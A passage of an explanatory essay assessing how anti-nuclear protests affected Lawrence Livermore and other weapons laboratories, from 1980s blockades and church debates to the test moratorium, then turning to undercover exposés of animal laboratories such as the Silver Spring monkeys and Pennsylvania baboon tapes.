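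Michael May, an associate director of the laboratory, argued in his 1986 Christian Science Monitor essay *Demonstrations* that the protesters were acting much like a government with a nuclear deterrent, because both put on a show of war to avoid a worse one. The uniforms, the training and the excitement reminded him of a medieval battle in a film. The essay is courteous, and May was criticising his own side too. But the comparison allowed him to treat the protest as a matter of how opponents behave toward each other, and he explicitly counted the issues behind it among the "little pictures".

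Some of this courtesy was policy. Bill Perry, the laboratory's director of public affairs, planned its response to the blockades of early 1982. He later told Stallone's newspaper, *It's About Times*, that he had "orchestrated the theme" that employees opposed war as much as the demonstrators did. He trained articulate, good-looking scientists to speak to the media, and set up a press room inside the fence so that reporters would be "surrounded by the right noise". Jack Kahn was repeating a message Perry had prepared when he said that June that employees and protesters had similar goals. Kahn may have believed it, as Brown clearly did, but statements by the laboratory's senior staff are poor evidence of what its employees were thinking.

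### Criticism from the churches

Criticism from churches hurt more than protests by strangers. According to MIT News, some of the scientists suffered greatly for their work, especially Christians who saw local churches attack the laboratory in the 1980s. Yee notes that churches in Livermore took a very different position from their national organisations, so much of the pressure presumably came from church leaders and from congregations elsewhere in the area. It was harder for a scientist to dismiss his own bishop, whose authority on moral questions he already accepted, than to dismiss a stranger sitting in the road as ignorant or rude.

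The Catholic bishops of the United States gave their judgement in May 1983, in a pastoral letter, National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983). They approved it by 238 votes to 9, according to the Tennessee Register's *Bishops wrestled with possibility of nuclear annihilation in pastoral letter*. The letter accepted nuclear deterrence, but only conditionally and for the time being. (Years later, 73 bishops went further and condemned deterrence outright in a report issued by Pax Christi USA, a Catholic peace organisation.)

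In response, several Catholic scientists from Livermore went to see John Cummins, the Bishop of Oakland, whose diocese included the laboratory. They persuaded him to hold a series of discussions, which he initially paid for. According to Brown, the scientists and their critics at first suspected each other's motives and talked past one another, but after a few years they were answering hard questions directly. The organisers kept the press out to discourage grandstanding. Almost 100 people attended the seventh meeting, held at the laboratory in December 1988.

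The bishops' conditional verdict drew the scientists into debate in a way the blockades had not, because they could accept the moral framework and still dispute whether their work met the conditions. However, Brown names no one who changed jobs as a result. He himself concluded that ethics should complement strategic planning, a view that does not require a weapons scientist to give up the work.

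Church pressure could also drive defence workers away from church. In November 1982, more than 100 clergy, social workers and past and present defence workers met at a theological school in Massachusetts to discuss how to counsel people unhappy in military jobs. The Christian Science Monitor's *When conscience and defense jobs collide* quotes a minister from Groton, Connecticut, many of whose congregation built Trident nuclear submarines. He was counselling some of them privately, but said that whenever he raised the subject, "we just see less and less of them".

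### Those who left, and the pressure on those who stayed

Perry resigned on 17 May 1982, giving up $50,000 a year and a staff of 25. He had joined the laboratory in 1980, at the age of 50, with no moral qualms, but his doubts grew while he worked there. He met Caldicott and was impressed by her. He heard a scientist admit to a reporter that weapons made up 60% of the laboratory's work, when Perry had understood it to be 40%. As demonstrations grew around the world, he could not believe that "all those millions were on the left-wing fringe". Perry said that no single event had made him leave, and he still believed in a strong national defence.

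The Christian Science Monitor's *Stiff penalties force review of antinuclear strategy* describes another departure, by a highly placed employee who became active in the freeze movement. He had noticed that when people asked his former colleagues about working on nuclear weapons, they would quickly reply that they only filed papers, or something similar. He doubted that any single demonstration would have a noticeable effect, but he thought the opposition had "a wearing-down effect" over a long period and said it had worn him down.

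The motives for other resignations are less clear. Peter Hagelstein, the physicist whose theory lay behind Livermore's X-ray laser, a proposed missile defence weapon, left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1986 and refused to say why. His new colleagues said that weapons research had troubled him, but they also mentioned the laboratory's management and his wish to return to academic life. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits* (1986) reports that a physicist who had worked with him at Livermore doubted that morality had much to do with his departure.

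Roy Woodruff, the head of weapons design, resigned his post in 1985. He objected that Edward Teller, the laboratory's most famous physicist, and Lowell Wood had given policymakers over-optimistic assessments of the X-ray laser, and that his managers did not want him to send letters correcting them. His objections had little to do with the protesters' case, and he continued to support the research. FoundSF's *UC Berkeley* describes how the laboratory punished him with a menial job in a "windowless cubbyhole".

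Brown thought Woodruff had been right to be concerned, but he insisted that Livermore left room for dissent. As proof, he said it had given Ray Kidder, an internal critic, the information for an independent study requested by six congressmen. A reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times' *‘A Gag on Science’* quotes the Energy Secretary, John Herrington, as saying that he did not favour scientists disagreeing in public if it would damage the laboratory.

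Marylia Kelley, a co-founder of Tri-Valley CAREs, recalls a harsher response in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2019). She says that when the laboratory found out that a scientist's wife belonged to the group, his boss took him into the hall and told him he would never advance, and he left for the University of Michigan. A laboratory spokesperson replied that it was unaware of such incidents and that employees were free to express their personal views. Kelley gives no name or date, so nobody else can check the story. She also says that the group lost some of its best members when scientists left the laboratory for reasons of conscience and moved away. If she is right, critics inside and outside the Livermore laboratory were helping each other.

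Some employees helped the group without sharing its aims. One brought unclassified pictures of nuclear tests to a meeting. He was not convinced the world should give up nuclear weapons, but he thought someone from outside should monitor the laboratory.

Resignations on openly moral grounds seem to have remained rare among weapons scientists. Andreas Toupadakis left Livermore's weapons programme in 2000, saying that his conscience did not allow him to continue. Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *Scientist quits Lawrence Livermore Lab and Condemns Nuclear Weapons* reported that activists thought he might be the first scientist to leave in mid-career to join the peace movement. An article archived at CPEO (2001), an environmental group, describes how another employee, called Trotts, resigned the following year. He had searched the web for information about the weapons programme and found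 watchdog groups' sites that questioned its purpose. He then found a State Department report that credited the weapons laboratories' computing programme with helping to modify a bomb, and resigned two days later.

### Leaflets in Silicon Valley

In 1983, while the Livermore Action Group was arguing about its strategy, a smaller group in Palo Alto, Community Against Nuclear Extinction (CANE), tried a different approach with weapons workers in Silicon Valley. Companies there had received nearly $4 billion in defence contracts in the 1982 fiscal year. CANE wrote leaflets about particular companies and handed them to the employees. Mary Klein, an organiser, told Evanoff (1983), in *Fighting the War at Home 1983*, that CANE wanted employees to talk to one another about military work and organise to get their companies out of it, and that it was not asking anyone to resign.

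Several workers wrote or telephoned to thank the group, and some said they had not known that their company made weapons components. Embarrassed executives circulated memos that acknowledged the contracts and defended them. At Westinghouse, managers put new "No Trespassing" signs on every section of fence. Evanoff was writing for the Abalone Alliance's newspaper about one of the alliance's own groups, so he had good reason to look for good news, and a few grateful replies are weak evidence of what the thousands of people who did not reply thought. The memos are better evidence, since executives probably would not have answered leaflets that nobody was discussing.

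Harry Adams, who worked on the Trident submarine's propulsion system at Westinghouse, joined CANE's demonstration against his employer. He confirmed that the leaflets got workers talking, but he disliked the group's style. He said he had been uncomfortable "standing in a circle, holding hands" and gazing upwards, and he thought other workers would feel even worse. He suggested round-table discussions instead. Catholic scientists at Livermore would soon have similar discussions with their bishop.

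CANE had an advantage over the Livermore blockaders. An engineer making electronic parts might not know where they ended up, so a leaflet could tell him something new about his job, whereas a warhead designer already knew what he was making. CANE also asked for less, because talking to a colleague at lunch is much easier than giving up a career. But it had little to offer people who did want to leave, and Evanoff found no organisation in the area with a programme to help them. In Boston, High Technology Professionals for Peace had opened an employment agency for such people, which made its first placements in November 1982. Companies that hired through it had to promise never to move the recruits onto military contracts.

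### The objection to Gusterson's neutrality

Gusterson declined to say whether the scientists or the protesters were right. In a passage quoted in Open Library's entry for *Nuclear rites*, he argues that policymakers, scientists and activists each claimed there was only one way to understand the world, and that anthropology could help by showing the "simultaneous plausibility and arbitrariness" of several ways.

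The reviewer in MIT Technology Review, who had also written a book about nuclear workers, admired Gusterson's sympathy for the weapons designers but thought he had confused respecting people's stories with giving up moral judgement. The reviewer complained that Gusterson would show how a community silenced its members' qualms, then avoid judging it by talking about "competing regimes of truth", a phrase from the philosopher Michel Foucault. The reviewer argued that both sides shared some moral ground, such as a duty to avoid causing pain. Livermore's scientists would say that deterrence prevents pain and their opponents would disagree, but their dispute is about consequences, and one side may be right.

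The objection is sound, and it affects how to read Gusterson's findings. Saying that the laboratory "absorbed" criticism suggests that the criticism deserved a better hearing. If deterrence did keep the peace, a designer who drove past the blockade unmoved had simply heard a weak argument. Secrecy, tests and friendships can explain why he held his view so easily, but they don't show that it was false. Gusterson's restraint did help his research, because people who expected a lecture would probably have told him much less.

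### Did the protests harden the staff?

The protests may have hardened the staff, but this evidence can't establish that, because nobody had measured employees' convictions before the blockades began. Brown says directly that the protests had this effect. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, told the Christian Science Monitor in 1983 that the demonstration had had little effect on employees. He felt very strongly that their work was in the country's best interests, and most employees the newspaper asked replied in almost the same words. But people whom protesters accuse in public are likely to sound surer than they feel. The staff could also have become more convinced on average without anyone changing their mind, if the doubters left.

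The other interpretation is that the protests reached only people who were already in doubt. This fits the known cases better, but it isn't quite right, because Perry had no doubts when he took the job. He acquired them partly because the job made him listen to critics all day. He had also never designed a bomb or waited for one to go off, and King was an administrator. Two of the clearest converts of the period had therefore missed most of the process by which Livermore turned physicists into weapons scientists. The blockaders most hoped to reach the designers, who had been through all of it.

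Both effects could have happened at once, in different people, and their relative size is unknown. Tamara Thompson of the Livermore Action Group said in 1983 that morale was low and more people were leaving, but the newspaper printed no figures to support her or Batzel. The laboratory had more than 8,000 employees at the end of the decade, and only a few departures are named. Ten years after going to jail, one former blockader admitted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Can the Scientists of War Turn to Peace?* that few of the protesters' ideas had "penetrated the front gate". The employee who spoke of wearing down expected recruitment to suffer in the long run. That effect would have been the least visible, because physics students who decide not to apply usually leave no record of their decision.

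Gusterson nevertheless concluded in his dissertation that the laboratory was weaker by the end of the 1980s, and that the movement was partly responsible, along with Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union and a decade of scandals inside Livermore. The movement also lobbied Washington and campaigned for local ballot measures, which didn't depend on changing weapons designers' minds.

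## Did protest change what weapons laboratories were allowed to do?

Protests changed the rules for weapons research several times, but the laboratories usually found another way to continue their work. This first happened at American universities during the Vietnam War, a decade before the Livermore blockades.

### Two universities give up their laboratories

In 1969 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for the Navy's nuclear missiles. Many of the students and professors who objected to the missile work wanted MIT to keep the laboratory and turn its engineers to civilian problems. A panel that MIT had appointed also favoured a shift towards civilian work. In November demonstrators picketed the laboratory until riot police cleared them. In May 1970 MIT announced that it would give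 up the laboratory. The laboratory became an independent non-profit company in 1973, named after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and later designed the guidance system for the Trident missile.

Much the same happened at Stanford, where the physicist Frank von Hippel was an assistant professor and a member of the new Faculty Senate. Von Hippel and Kurokawa's *Citizen Scientist* describes how students occupied a campus laboratory that did secret research for the Army and invited the faculty in for tea and home-made cookies. The staff had locked up the classified documents, so the university didn't have to rush, and the senate voted to end secret research on campus. Robert Hofstadter, a Nobel laureate in physics, protested that the vote infringed his academic freedom. Von Hippel replied that medical researchers weren't free to do whatever they liked to human subjects either.

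The students then learned that the research would continue at the nearby Stanford Research Institute, which the university owned. They were furious and occupied the building where the university's president had his office, but voted to leave after busloads of sheriff's deputies arrived. Many of the protesters had wanted the university to control the institute more tightly, but in 1970 Stanford cut its ties and lost all control over the institute, which kept its military contracts.

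The protests very probably caused both separations. Each university acted within about a year, after debating the protesters' complaints, and no other event explains the timing as well. But the separations were a poor match for what the protesters had demanded. A university could quiet its campus by moving the work elsewhere, and the government was willing to pay for missile guidance whoever owned the laboratory.

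The sit-ins had a slower effect through some of the people who took part. After the second occupation, some Stanford students began breaking windows, while others persuaded the university to give credit for workshops on public policy. One workshop proposed that Congress have scientific advisers, which led to fellowships that still place dozens of scientists and engineers on congressional staffs every year. Von Hippel, who advised that workshop, gave up particle physics for arms control, and in 1993 he helped persuade the weapons laboratories to give up their last planned nuclear tests.

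### The bombing at Wisconsin

*Disrupting Science* (Moore, 2007) describes how, by the late 1960s, some radicals had moved from argument to confronting scientists at work and at home, and occasionally to attacking them. The worst attack came early on 24 August 1970, when four young men blew up a van full of explosives beside Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. They meant to destroy the Army Mathematics Research Center on the upper floors. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist who was working through the night and had nothing to do with the centre. It did much more damage to the physics department than to the centre, which kept its Army contract for years afterwards.

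Students in Madison had long campaigned against the centre, mostly by lawful means. The bombing probably ruined that campaign, but its effect on the national movement is much less certain. Histories of the protests in Madison often treat the bombing as the moment when the movement there lost its moral standing and many of its supporters, which is plausible. The campus was quieter that autumn, but so were campuses all over the country. American troops were leaving Vietnam, and many students knew from the new draft lottery that the Army would not call them up. Opposition to the war was still strong enough to bring hundreds of thousands of people to Washington the following April.

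Moore argues more broadly that scientists in these years lost some of their authority to speak unchallenged on public questions, even as scientific evidence came to matter more in politics. She attributes much of this change to scientists who themselves organised against military research. But she also lists other causes, including pollution, radioactive fallout and the drug thalidomide, any of which could have weakened public trust without any protests.

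### The University of California keeps its contract

Unlike MIT and Stanford, the University of California kept its ties to its two weapons laboratories. The Conversion Project began its campaign against the laboratories in 1976. It wanted them to do civilian work, and it wanted an independent review of their environmental dangers and a public review of the university's role. More than a hundred people signed its first letter to the regents. The members soon decided that the university would never reform the laboratories and was only lending them a "mantle of legitimacy", so they also demanded that it cut its ties, as MIT had done with the maker of missile guidance systems.

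The campaign won some access. The university held public meetings on the contracts, and a lawsuit gave the group the right to put its literature in Livermore's visitor centre. The group could also use the laboratory's auditorium if an employee asked on its behalf, and one evening a retired rear admiral and an economist criticised the arms race there. Six members held a sit-in at the office of the university's president, David Saxon. A jury acquitted them of trespass, and one juror later joined the group.

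Jerry Brown, the governor of California, also supported ending the university's role, but he did not have the votes on the board of regents. He then proposed stricter oversight, which Saxon and most of the regents weakened. In 1981 the group's members told Science for the People that they had "failed to achieve any of our stated goals", and that the challenge might even have improved the laboratories' public relations. Their assessment is probably accurate, since campaigners rarely understate their own success.

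Scandal did not end the contract either. From 1986 to 1990, about a dozen Berkeley professors kept the rest of the faculty informed about the university's response to Roy Woodruff's complaint that colleagues had oversold the X-ray laser. According to FoundSF, five of the eight scientists interviewed for a federal audit of the laser said the auditors had misrepresented them. One of the auditors took a better-paid job at Livermore soon after the report came out. When a congressional committee investigated, university lawyers questioned prospective witnesses before the committee's staff could. In February 1990 the university's president sat on stage at Livermore while President George H. W. Bush praised the laboratory's next missile defence scheme.

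The university lost sole control of Livermore in 2007, when a company in which it was one of several partners took over. The federal government had opened the contracts for both laboratories to competition after a series of security lapses and management failures, mainly at Los Alamos. The protesters' demand was partly met after 30 years, but for reasons that had little to do with them. The change also made protest harder. Marylia Kelley of Tri-Valley CAREs told Physics Today that her group could no longer get documents under California's public records law and had only the federal law left.

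### An incinerator and a bunker-busting bomb

Tri-Valley CAREs had more success with narrower targets. In the 1980s Livermore planned a huge incinerator for radioactive and toxic waste but never built it. Kelley says that laboratory officials credited her group with stopping it. Such an admission from opponents would be strong evidence, but Kelley is the only source for it and names none of the officials. Her claim is still quite believable, because an incinerator needs environmental permits and its smoke worries even people who have no objection to nuclear deterrence. However, residents of many American towns were fighting waste incinerators in those years, so Livermore's might have failed even without an anti-nuclear group nearby.

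Kelley also told Physics Today that her group was "a huge part" of why the United States never developed the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a version of Livermore's B-83 bomb meant to destroy bunkers deep underground. Tri-Valley CAREs took its research on the project to Congress during the debates of 2002 and 2003, and Congress refused to fund the weapon in 2004 and 2005. David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on the laboratories' budget, did the most to stop it. Watchdog groups may well have given him and his colleagues useful arguments, but supporting the claim of a "huge" part would take some evidence that he would have approved the money without them.

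The group also opposed the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that Livermore built anyway for $3.5 billion. The White House and the laboratory's directors badly wanted the laser, whereas nobody outside the laboratory had much reason to fight for an incinerator. Environmental law at least gives neighbours a formal part in such decisions without requiring them to win an argument about deterrence first. The Conversion Project used it in 1979, when it brought experts on earthquakes and plutonium leaks to a public hearing on the laboratory. *Environmental group opposes increased plutonium research at LLNL* (Strzemp, 2026) reports that campaigners were still using it in June 2026, during public consultation on a federal plan to make more plutonium cores for warheads.

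### The freeze and Ronald Reagan

In 1979 and 1980 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, drafted the proposal for a joint American and Soviet nuclear freeze that the Livermore blockaders later took up. Although the idea was very popular with voters, the two governments never negotiated a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting one in 1983, but it was not binding and had so many qualifications that it changed nothing, according to *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025).

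The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the movement succeeded anyway, because it frightened the Reagan administration into changing course. His strongest evidence comes from Reagan's officials. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, chaired a group from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. In April 1982, shortly after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

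These officials had no wish to flatter the protesters, so their testimony is good evidence that the White House took the movement seriously. It is weaker evidence of a change in policy, since a worried government may change only its rhetoric. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf describes such a policy change in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018). He says that Reagan had meant to put off arms talks until he had finished modernising the American arsenal, but that pressure from the freeze movement led his administration to start talks with the Soviets earlier and prepare its proposals faster.

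Knopf joined the freeze movement as a student, but he credits it with less than Wittner does. He found that protest can put arms control on a government's agenda, and can sometimes push a particular proposal to the top, as protests against radioactive fallout did with a test ban in the 1950s. Once serious negotiations begin, protesters have little influence on the details. If they like the resulting treaty, they can help again by lobbying the Senate to ratify it.

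Knopf (1998) also tested this statistically. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* reports that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War, even with other factors in the analysis. Such a result can still mislead, because frightening events may prompt both protests and talks without either causing the other. Knopf's case studies of what officials did and said are therefore at least as important as the statistics.

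James Goodby, a retired ambassador, raised a different objection at a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's work. He agreed that public pressure affected foreign policy, but thought Wittner wrote as if presidents arrived in office with no opinions. Goodby considered Reagan the most anti-nuclear president since the invention of the bomb. If so, the movement may have pushed him towards something he already wanted. Knopf accepts this possibility and mentions evidence that the freeze campaign brought out Reagan's hidden dislike of nuclear weapons.

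The dispute over Reagan's "zero option" shows how hard it is to separate these influences. In November 1981 he proposed that both sides give up all their medium-range missiles in Europe. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, sees this as a concession to the anti-nuclear mood, but some officials said they had designed the offer so that Moscow would refuse it. Both explanations could be true, since a government that felt no public pressure would have little need for an insincere peace offer. The offer mattered anyway, because in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty that eliminated these missiles.

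### Gorbachev and the scientists who advised him

The Soviet Union agreed because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. Many people give him most of the credit for ending the arms race, and others give it to Reagan. Wittner argues that the peace movement had converted Gorbachev, and quotes his 1988 statement that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar groups. Gorbachev had a diplomatic reason to say this, since he wanted Western public opinion on his side. But he had also acted on this thinking despite opposition. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and did not resume them in 1986, although Reagan would not join him and the Soviet military objected.

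Some of this influence came through personal contact. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that networks of scientists and doctors from both sides of the Cold War affected Soviet policy from Khrushchev's time onwards. Von Hippel belonged to one of these networks. After Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, Soviet academicians invited von Hippel and some colleagues to Moscow to discuss how to end the arms race. Two years later, the Americans discovered that the same academicians were advising Gorbachev. One of them, Evgeny Velikhov, had travelled to Britain with him just before he took power, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

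This is good evidence that people outside government had an effect, but those people were very different from the Livermore blockaders. Gorbachev trusted Velikhov, and von Hippel could explain how to verify a test ban. The mass movement may have helped them by making arms control urgent, but the blockaders shouldn't be credited with what the physicists achieved in meetings.

### How Congress stopped the tests

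The movement's clearest effect on the laboratories' work was the end of nuclear testing. After the freeze stalled, activists concentrated on a test ban as a practical first step. A petition for a joint halt to testing collected more than a million signatures in three months. In 1986 a new group, American Peace Test, began bringing thousands of people to the Nevada test site to risk arrest. That year the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests. It approved similar measures in the next two years, but the Senate blocked them each time.

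In 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year moratorium, according to the League of Conservation Voters. Mike Kopetski, the Oregon Democrat who proposed it, had taken part in the Nevada protests. This time the Senate agreed, voting 68 to 26 for a version that stopped tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more for limited purposes, and ended them after September 1996 unless another country was still testing. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, called the plan "irresponsible", the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported. President Bush also disliked it, but its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with money for Texas, his home state, and he signed it on 2 October.

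The two House votes help to separate the effect of protest from that of events abroad. About 60% of those voting supported the cut in 1986, and about 59% supported the moratorium in 1992, although the later measure was stricter. The House majority therefore already existed during the Cold War, when the movement was strong. The change came in the Senate, and by then the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russia had stopped testing, and France had announced its own moratorium, apparently surprising its military, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). Protest and lobbying probably gave Congress a measure ready to pass, and events abroad then made it safe for cautious senators to vote for it.

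Soviet citizens deserve some of the credit for those events. In February 1989 an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas, and the public outrage forced the authorities to close the main Soviet test site. Von Hippel (2019) writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* that Moscow then moved its tests to the Arctic but, facing international protests, managed only one more, in October 1990. Cortright says less about Kazakhstan and more about American campaigners, whose work he saw more closely because he led one of the American groups behind the petition.

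The blockaders at Livermore played a smaller part. One of them later called their action "a modest contribution" to the worldwide movement that made the test ban possible, in an article for Waging Nonviolence, and that seems fair.

### What the laboratories got in return

In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. She surprised her staff by asking for a meeting first. Von Hippel attended, possibly because Daniel Ellsberg, the former Livermore blockader, had passed von Hippel's memo against testing to incoming officials. Ray Kidder, Livermore's internal critic, by then retired, also attended. The law allowed tests only for specific problems of safety or reliability, and the two men argued that the laboratories had not shown any.

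Von Hippel remembers that when O'Leary was not convinced, Al Narath, the director of Sandia, told her the laboratories could agree with her if they got as much money for not testing as they had for testing. He was recalling this 26 years later, but what followed fits his story. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July. The White House then guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year and left the laboratories largely free to decide how to spend it.

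The laboratories spent the money on checking warheads without exploding them. Los Alamos and Livermore built some of the world's fastest computers to simulate how a warhead implodes, and compared the simulations with experiments on small amounts of plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Livermore also built the National Ignition Facility, which uses 192 laser beams to crush a tiny pellet of frozen hydrogen fuel until it fuses. In December 2022, for the first time, the fuel released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target.

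The laser also helped Livermore survive. In 1992 George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, had proposed ending all weapons work there and turning it into a centre for civilian technology, the Christian Science Monitor reported. The blockaders had asked for this ten years earlier. Some officials in the Clinton administration also thought the country no longer needed two warhead design laboratories. Von Hippel calls the laser a "lifeline" for Livermore. The test ban that the protesters wanted therefore came with a bargain that made their other main goal, converting the laboratory to civilian work, much less likely. Livermore might have survived without the laser, but the national weapons budget had been falling since the end of the Cold War and rose again only when this programme began.

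The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, so it has never come into force.

New warheads have remained disputed. The laboratories first argued that they could not maintain the existing designs without tests and should replace them with sturdier ones. By 2008 most of the weapons establishment had concluded that the old designs would last. Livermore is now working on the W87-1, a warhead for land-based missiles. Von Hippel describes it as a variant of an existing weapon, while Kelley calls it a completely new design that exists mainly to keep Livermore in business. She fears that the government will one day have to choose between trusting an untested warhead and resuming nuclear tests in Nevada.

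Livermore is still mainly a weapons laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) shows $2.3 billion for Livermore's weapons activities in the 2026 fiscal year and a request for $2.84 billion in 2027, a rise of 24%. The department's total request for Livermore is $3.2 billion, the highest ever, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *Huge Increase for “Modernizing” Nuclear Weapons Production; Science Budget Slashed*. Nearly nine-tenths of it would go to weapons. By von Hippel's count, the United States already spent more on its weapons programme in 2019 than it had during the Cold War, though the arsenal was about 80% smaller.

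The United States has kept its moratorium on nuclear testing since 1992. In autumn 2025 President Trump said that the country would test again, but his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the government was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time". Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) noted that the 2027 budget request had no separate line for tests. On 30 September 2026 the government set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to practise detecting other countries' nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the weapons programme. Specialists interviewed for Defense News in Losey's *Experts* (2025) thought that a return to full testing would mostly help other countries catch up. The United States has carried out about half of all nuclear tests in history, so even strong supporters of nuclear weapons have a good reason to keep the moratorium.

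## How did undercover exposés of animal laboratories change the law?

Opponents of nuclear weapons rarely saw what went on inside Livermore, but opponents of animal experiments could get into laboratories much more easily because most animal laboratories needed helpers and did not run security checks on them. In May 1981 Alex Pacheco, a student in Washington, volunteered at the Institute for Behavioral Research in Silver Spring, Maryland. He had chosen the laboratory nearest his home from a list of those funded by the government. The year before, he and Ingrid Newkirk had founded People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which was still little more than a group of friends when he volunteered.

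### The Silver Spring monkeys

Edward Taub, the psychologist who ran the laboratory, wanted to help people regain use of their limbs after a stroke. He kept 17 macaques, and in most of them surgeons had cut the nerves that carry sensation from one or both arms. The muscles still worked, but a monkey usually stopped using an arm it could not feel. Taub had found that if he restrained the good arm, the monkey began to use the numb one. He planned to retrain the monkeys, then kill them and examine their nervous systems.

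Monkeys tend to treat a numb arm as a foreign object and bite it. Pacheco asked to work at night and photographed open wounds, missing fingers and filthy cages. While Taub was on holiday that summer, Pacheco brought in five visitors, who wrote statements about what they saw. At least four of them were active in animal rights groups, according to the Departmental Grant Appeals Board's *Decision No. 538* (1984). On 11 September police searched the laboratory and took all the monkeys away, in front of reporters whom PETA had tipped off.

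Taub said Pacheco had set him up. Two student caretakers, who had missed one day's work between them in the previous 14 months, failed to turn up on seven days of Taub's holiday, so the room was much dirtier than usual. This is a good reason to be cautious about the photographs of dirt, but it does not explain why, as Taub admitted, no veterinarian had examined the monkeys for two years. He said he knew more about such injuries than a veterinarian would.

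In November 1981 a judge found Taub guilty of failing to provide veterinary care for six monkeys and acquitted him of the other charges. At a second trial the next summer, a jury convicted him over only one monkey, Nero. The state's highest court, the Maryland Court of Appeals, dismissed that charge too in *Edward Taub v. State of Maryland* (1983), without deciding whether Taub had neglected Nero. It held that the state's cruelty law did not apply to research under a federal programme, which already had its own rules on animal care.

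The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had suspended Taub's grant in October 1981 and ended it in August 1982. The Departmental Grant Appeals Board rejected Taub's appeal because his institute had not made the repairs NIH required and had no veterinarian making regular visits. But it also concluded that the monkeys' injuries were largely unavoidable after such surgery. Two NIH officials had argued the opposite in 1983, saying that monkeys at NIH had developed no comparable wounds after the same operation. Perhaps the surgery makes wounds likely and good care makes them less so. The failings that were still upheld after two trials and two appeals were much less shocking than the photographs.

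PETA fought for custody of the monkeys for a decade and lost. In January 1990, researchers anaesthetised one that had fallen ill and recorded from his brain before killing him. They found that an area 8 to 10 millimetres wide, which would normally respond to the hand, now responded to the face. The finding helped to overturn the belief that an adult brain cannot reorganise itself. Taub also used his work to develop a treatment for stroke patients, who wear a restraint on the good arm and practise with the weak one for several hours a day. He died in November 2026, aged 95, and VEJA's *Quem foi Edward Taub, polêmico neurocientista que ajudou vítimas de AVC* (2026) describes him as both controversial and a help to stroke victims. His treatment is evidence against the view that animal experiments teach nothing, but it does not justify the laboratory's conditions, since a veterinarian's visits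 would hardly have affected the results.

### The Pennsylvania tapes

On 28 May 1984 members of the Animal Liberation Front, an underground network that breaks into laboratories, stole about 60 hours of videotape from the University of Pennsylvania. The tapes showed Thomas Gennarelli's team using a hydraulic machine to jerk baboons' heads violently, as a car crash would. The team had filmed its own work, so nobody could accuse activists of staging the scenes. PETA cut the tapes into a 26-minute film, *Unnecessary Fuss*, in which researchers laugh at injured baboons, smoke during surgery and operate on an animal that does not seem properly sedated.

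Charles McCarthy, who ran the NIH office responsible for animal welfare, at first refused to investigate on the basis of an edited film, and PETA held back the full tapes for about a year. When his staff got the tapes, they found that the film repeatedly showed the mistreatment of one baboon as if it had happened to many of the roughly 150 in the study. They also counted about 25 errors in the narration, which at one point described spilled water as acid. But they did find "extraordinarily serious violations" of the NIH guide to animal care. The anaesthesia was questionable, the operating room was dirty, and most of the baboons had not seen a veterinarian before or after surgery.

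The university defended the research. In October 1984 its newspaper, the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, printed a paper by Gennarelli on his work, and in May 1985 the university's president wrote to members of Congress about the laboratory. About 100 activists occupied offices at NIH for four days from 15 July 1985. Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, suspended the laboratory's grant of about $1 million a year. She had just read a critical preliminary report from NIH's investigators, so the sit-in probably influenced the timing of her decision more than the decision itself.

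That autumn the university agreed to pay the government a $4,000 fine (Ma, 1985, *Monkey Labs Get Fed Fines*), and the laboratory closed. PETA's *Unnecessary Fuss* page credits the film with ending all federal funding for the experiments, which is fair if the credit includes the investigation that the film prompted. Head injury research continued with other animals. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a 2011 study of brain injury in pigs among the papers linked to a Pennsylvania head injury grant.

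Four academic organisations told Heckler that appearing to give in to activists would encourage more break-ins. They had some reason to worry. The Laboratory Primate Newsletter reported that NIH had also withheld money from the City of Hope medical centre in California after a raid there. But NIH would have struggled to defend ignoring real violations just because burglars had revealed them.

### What Congress passed in 1985

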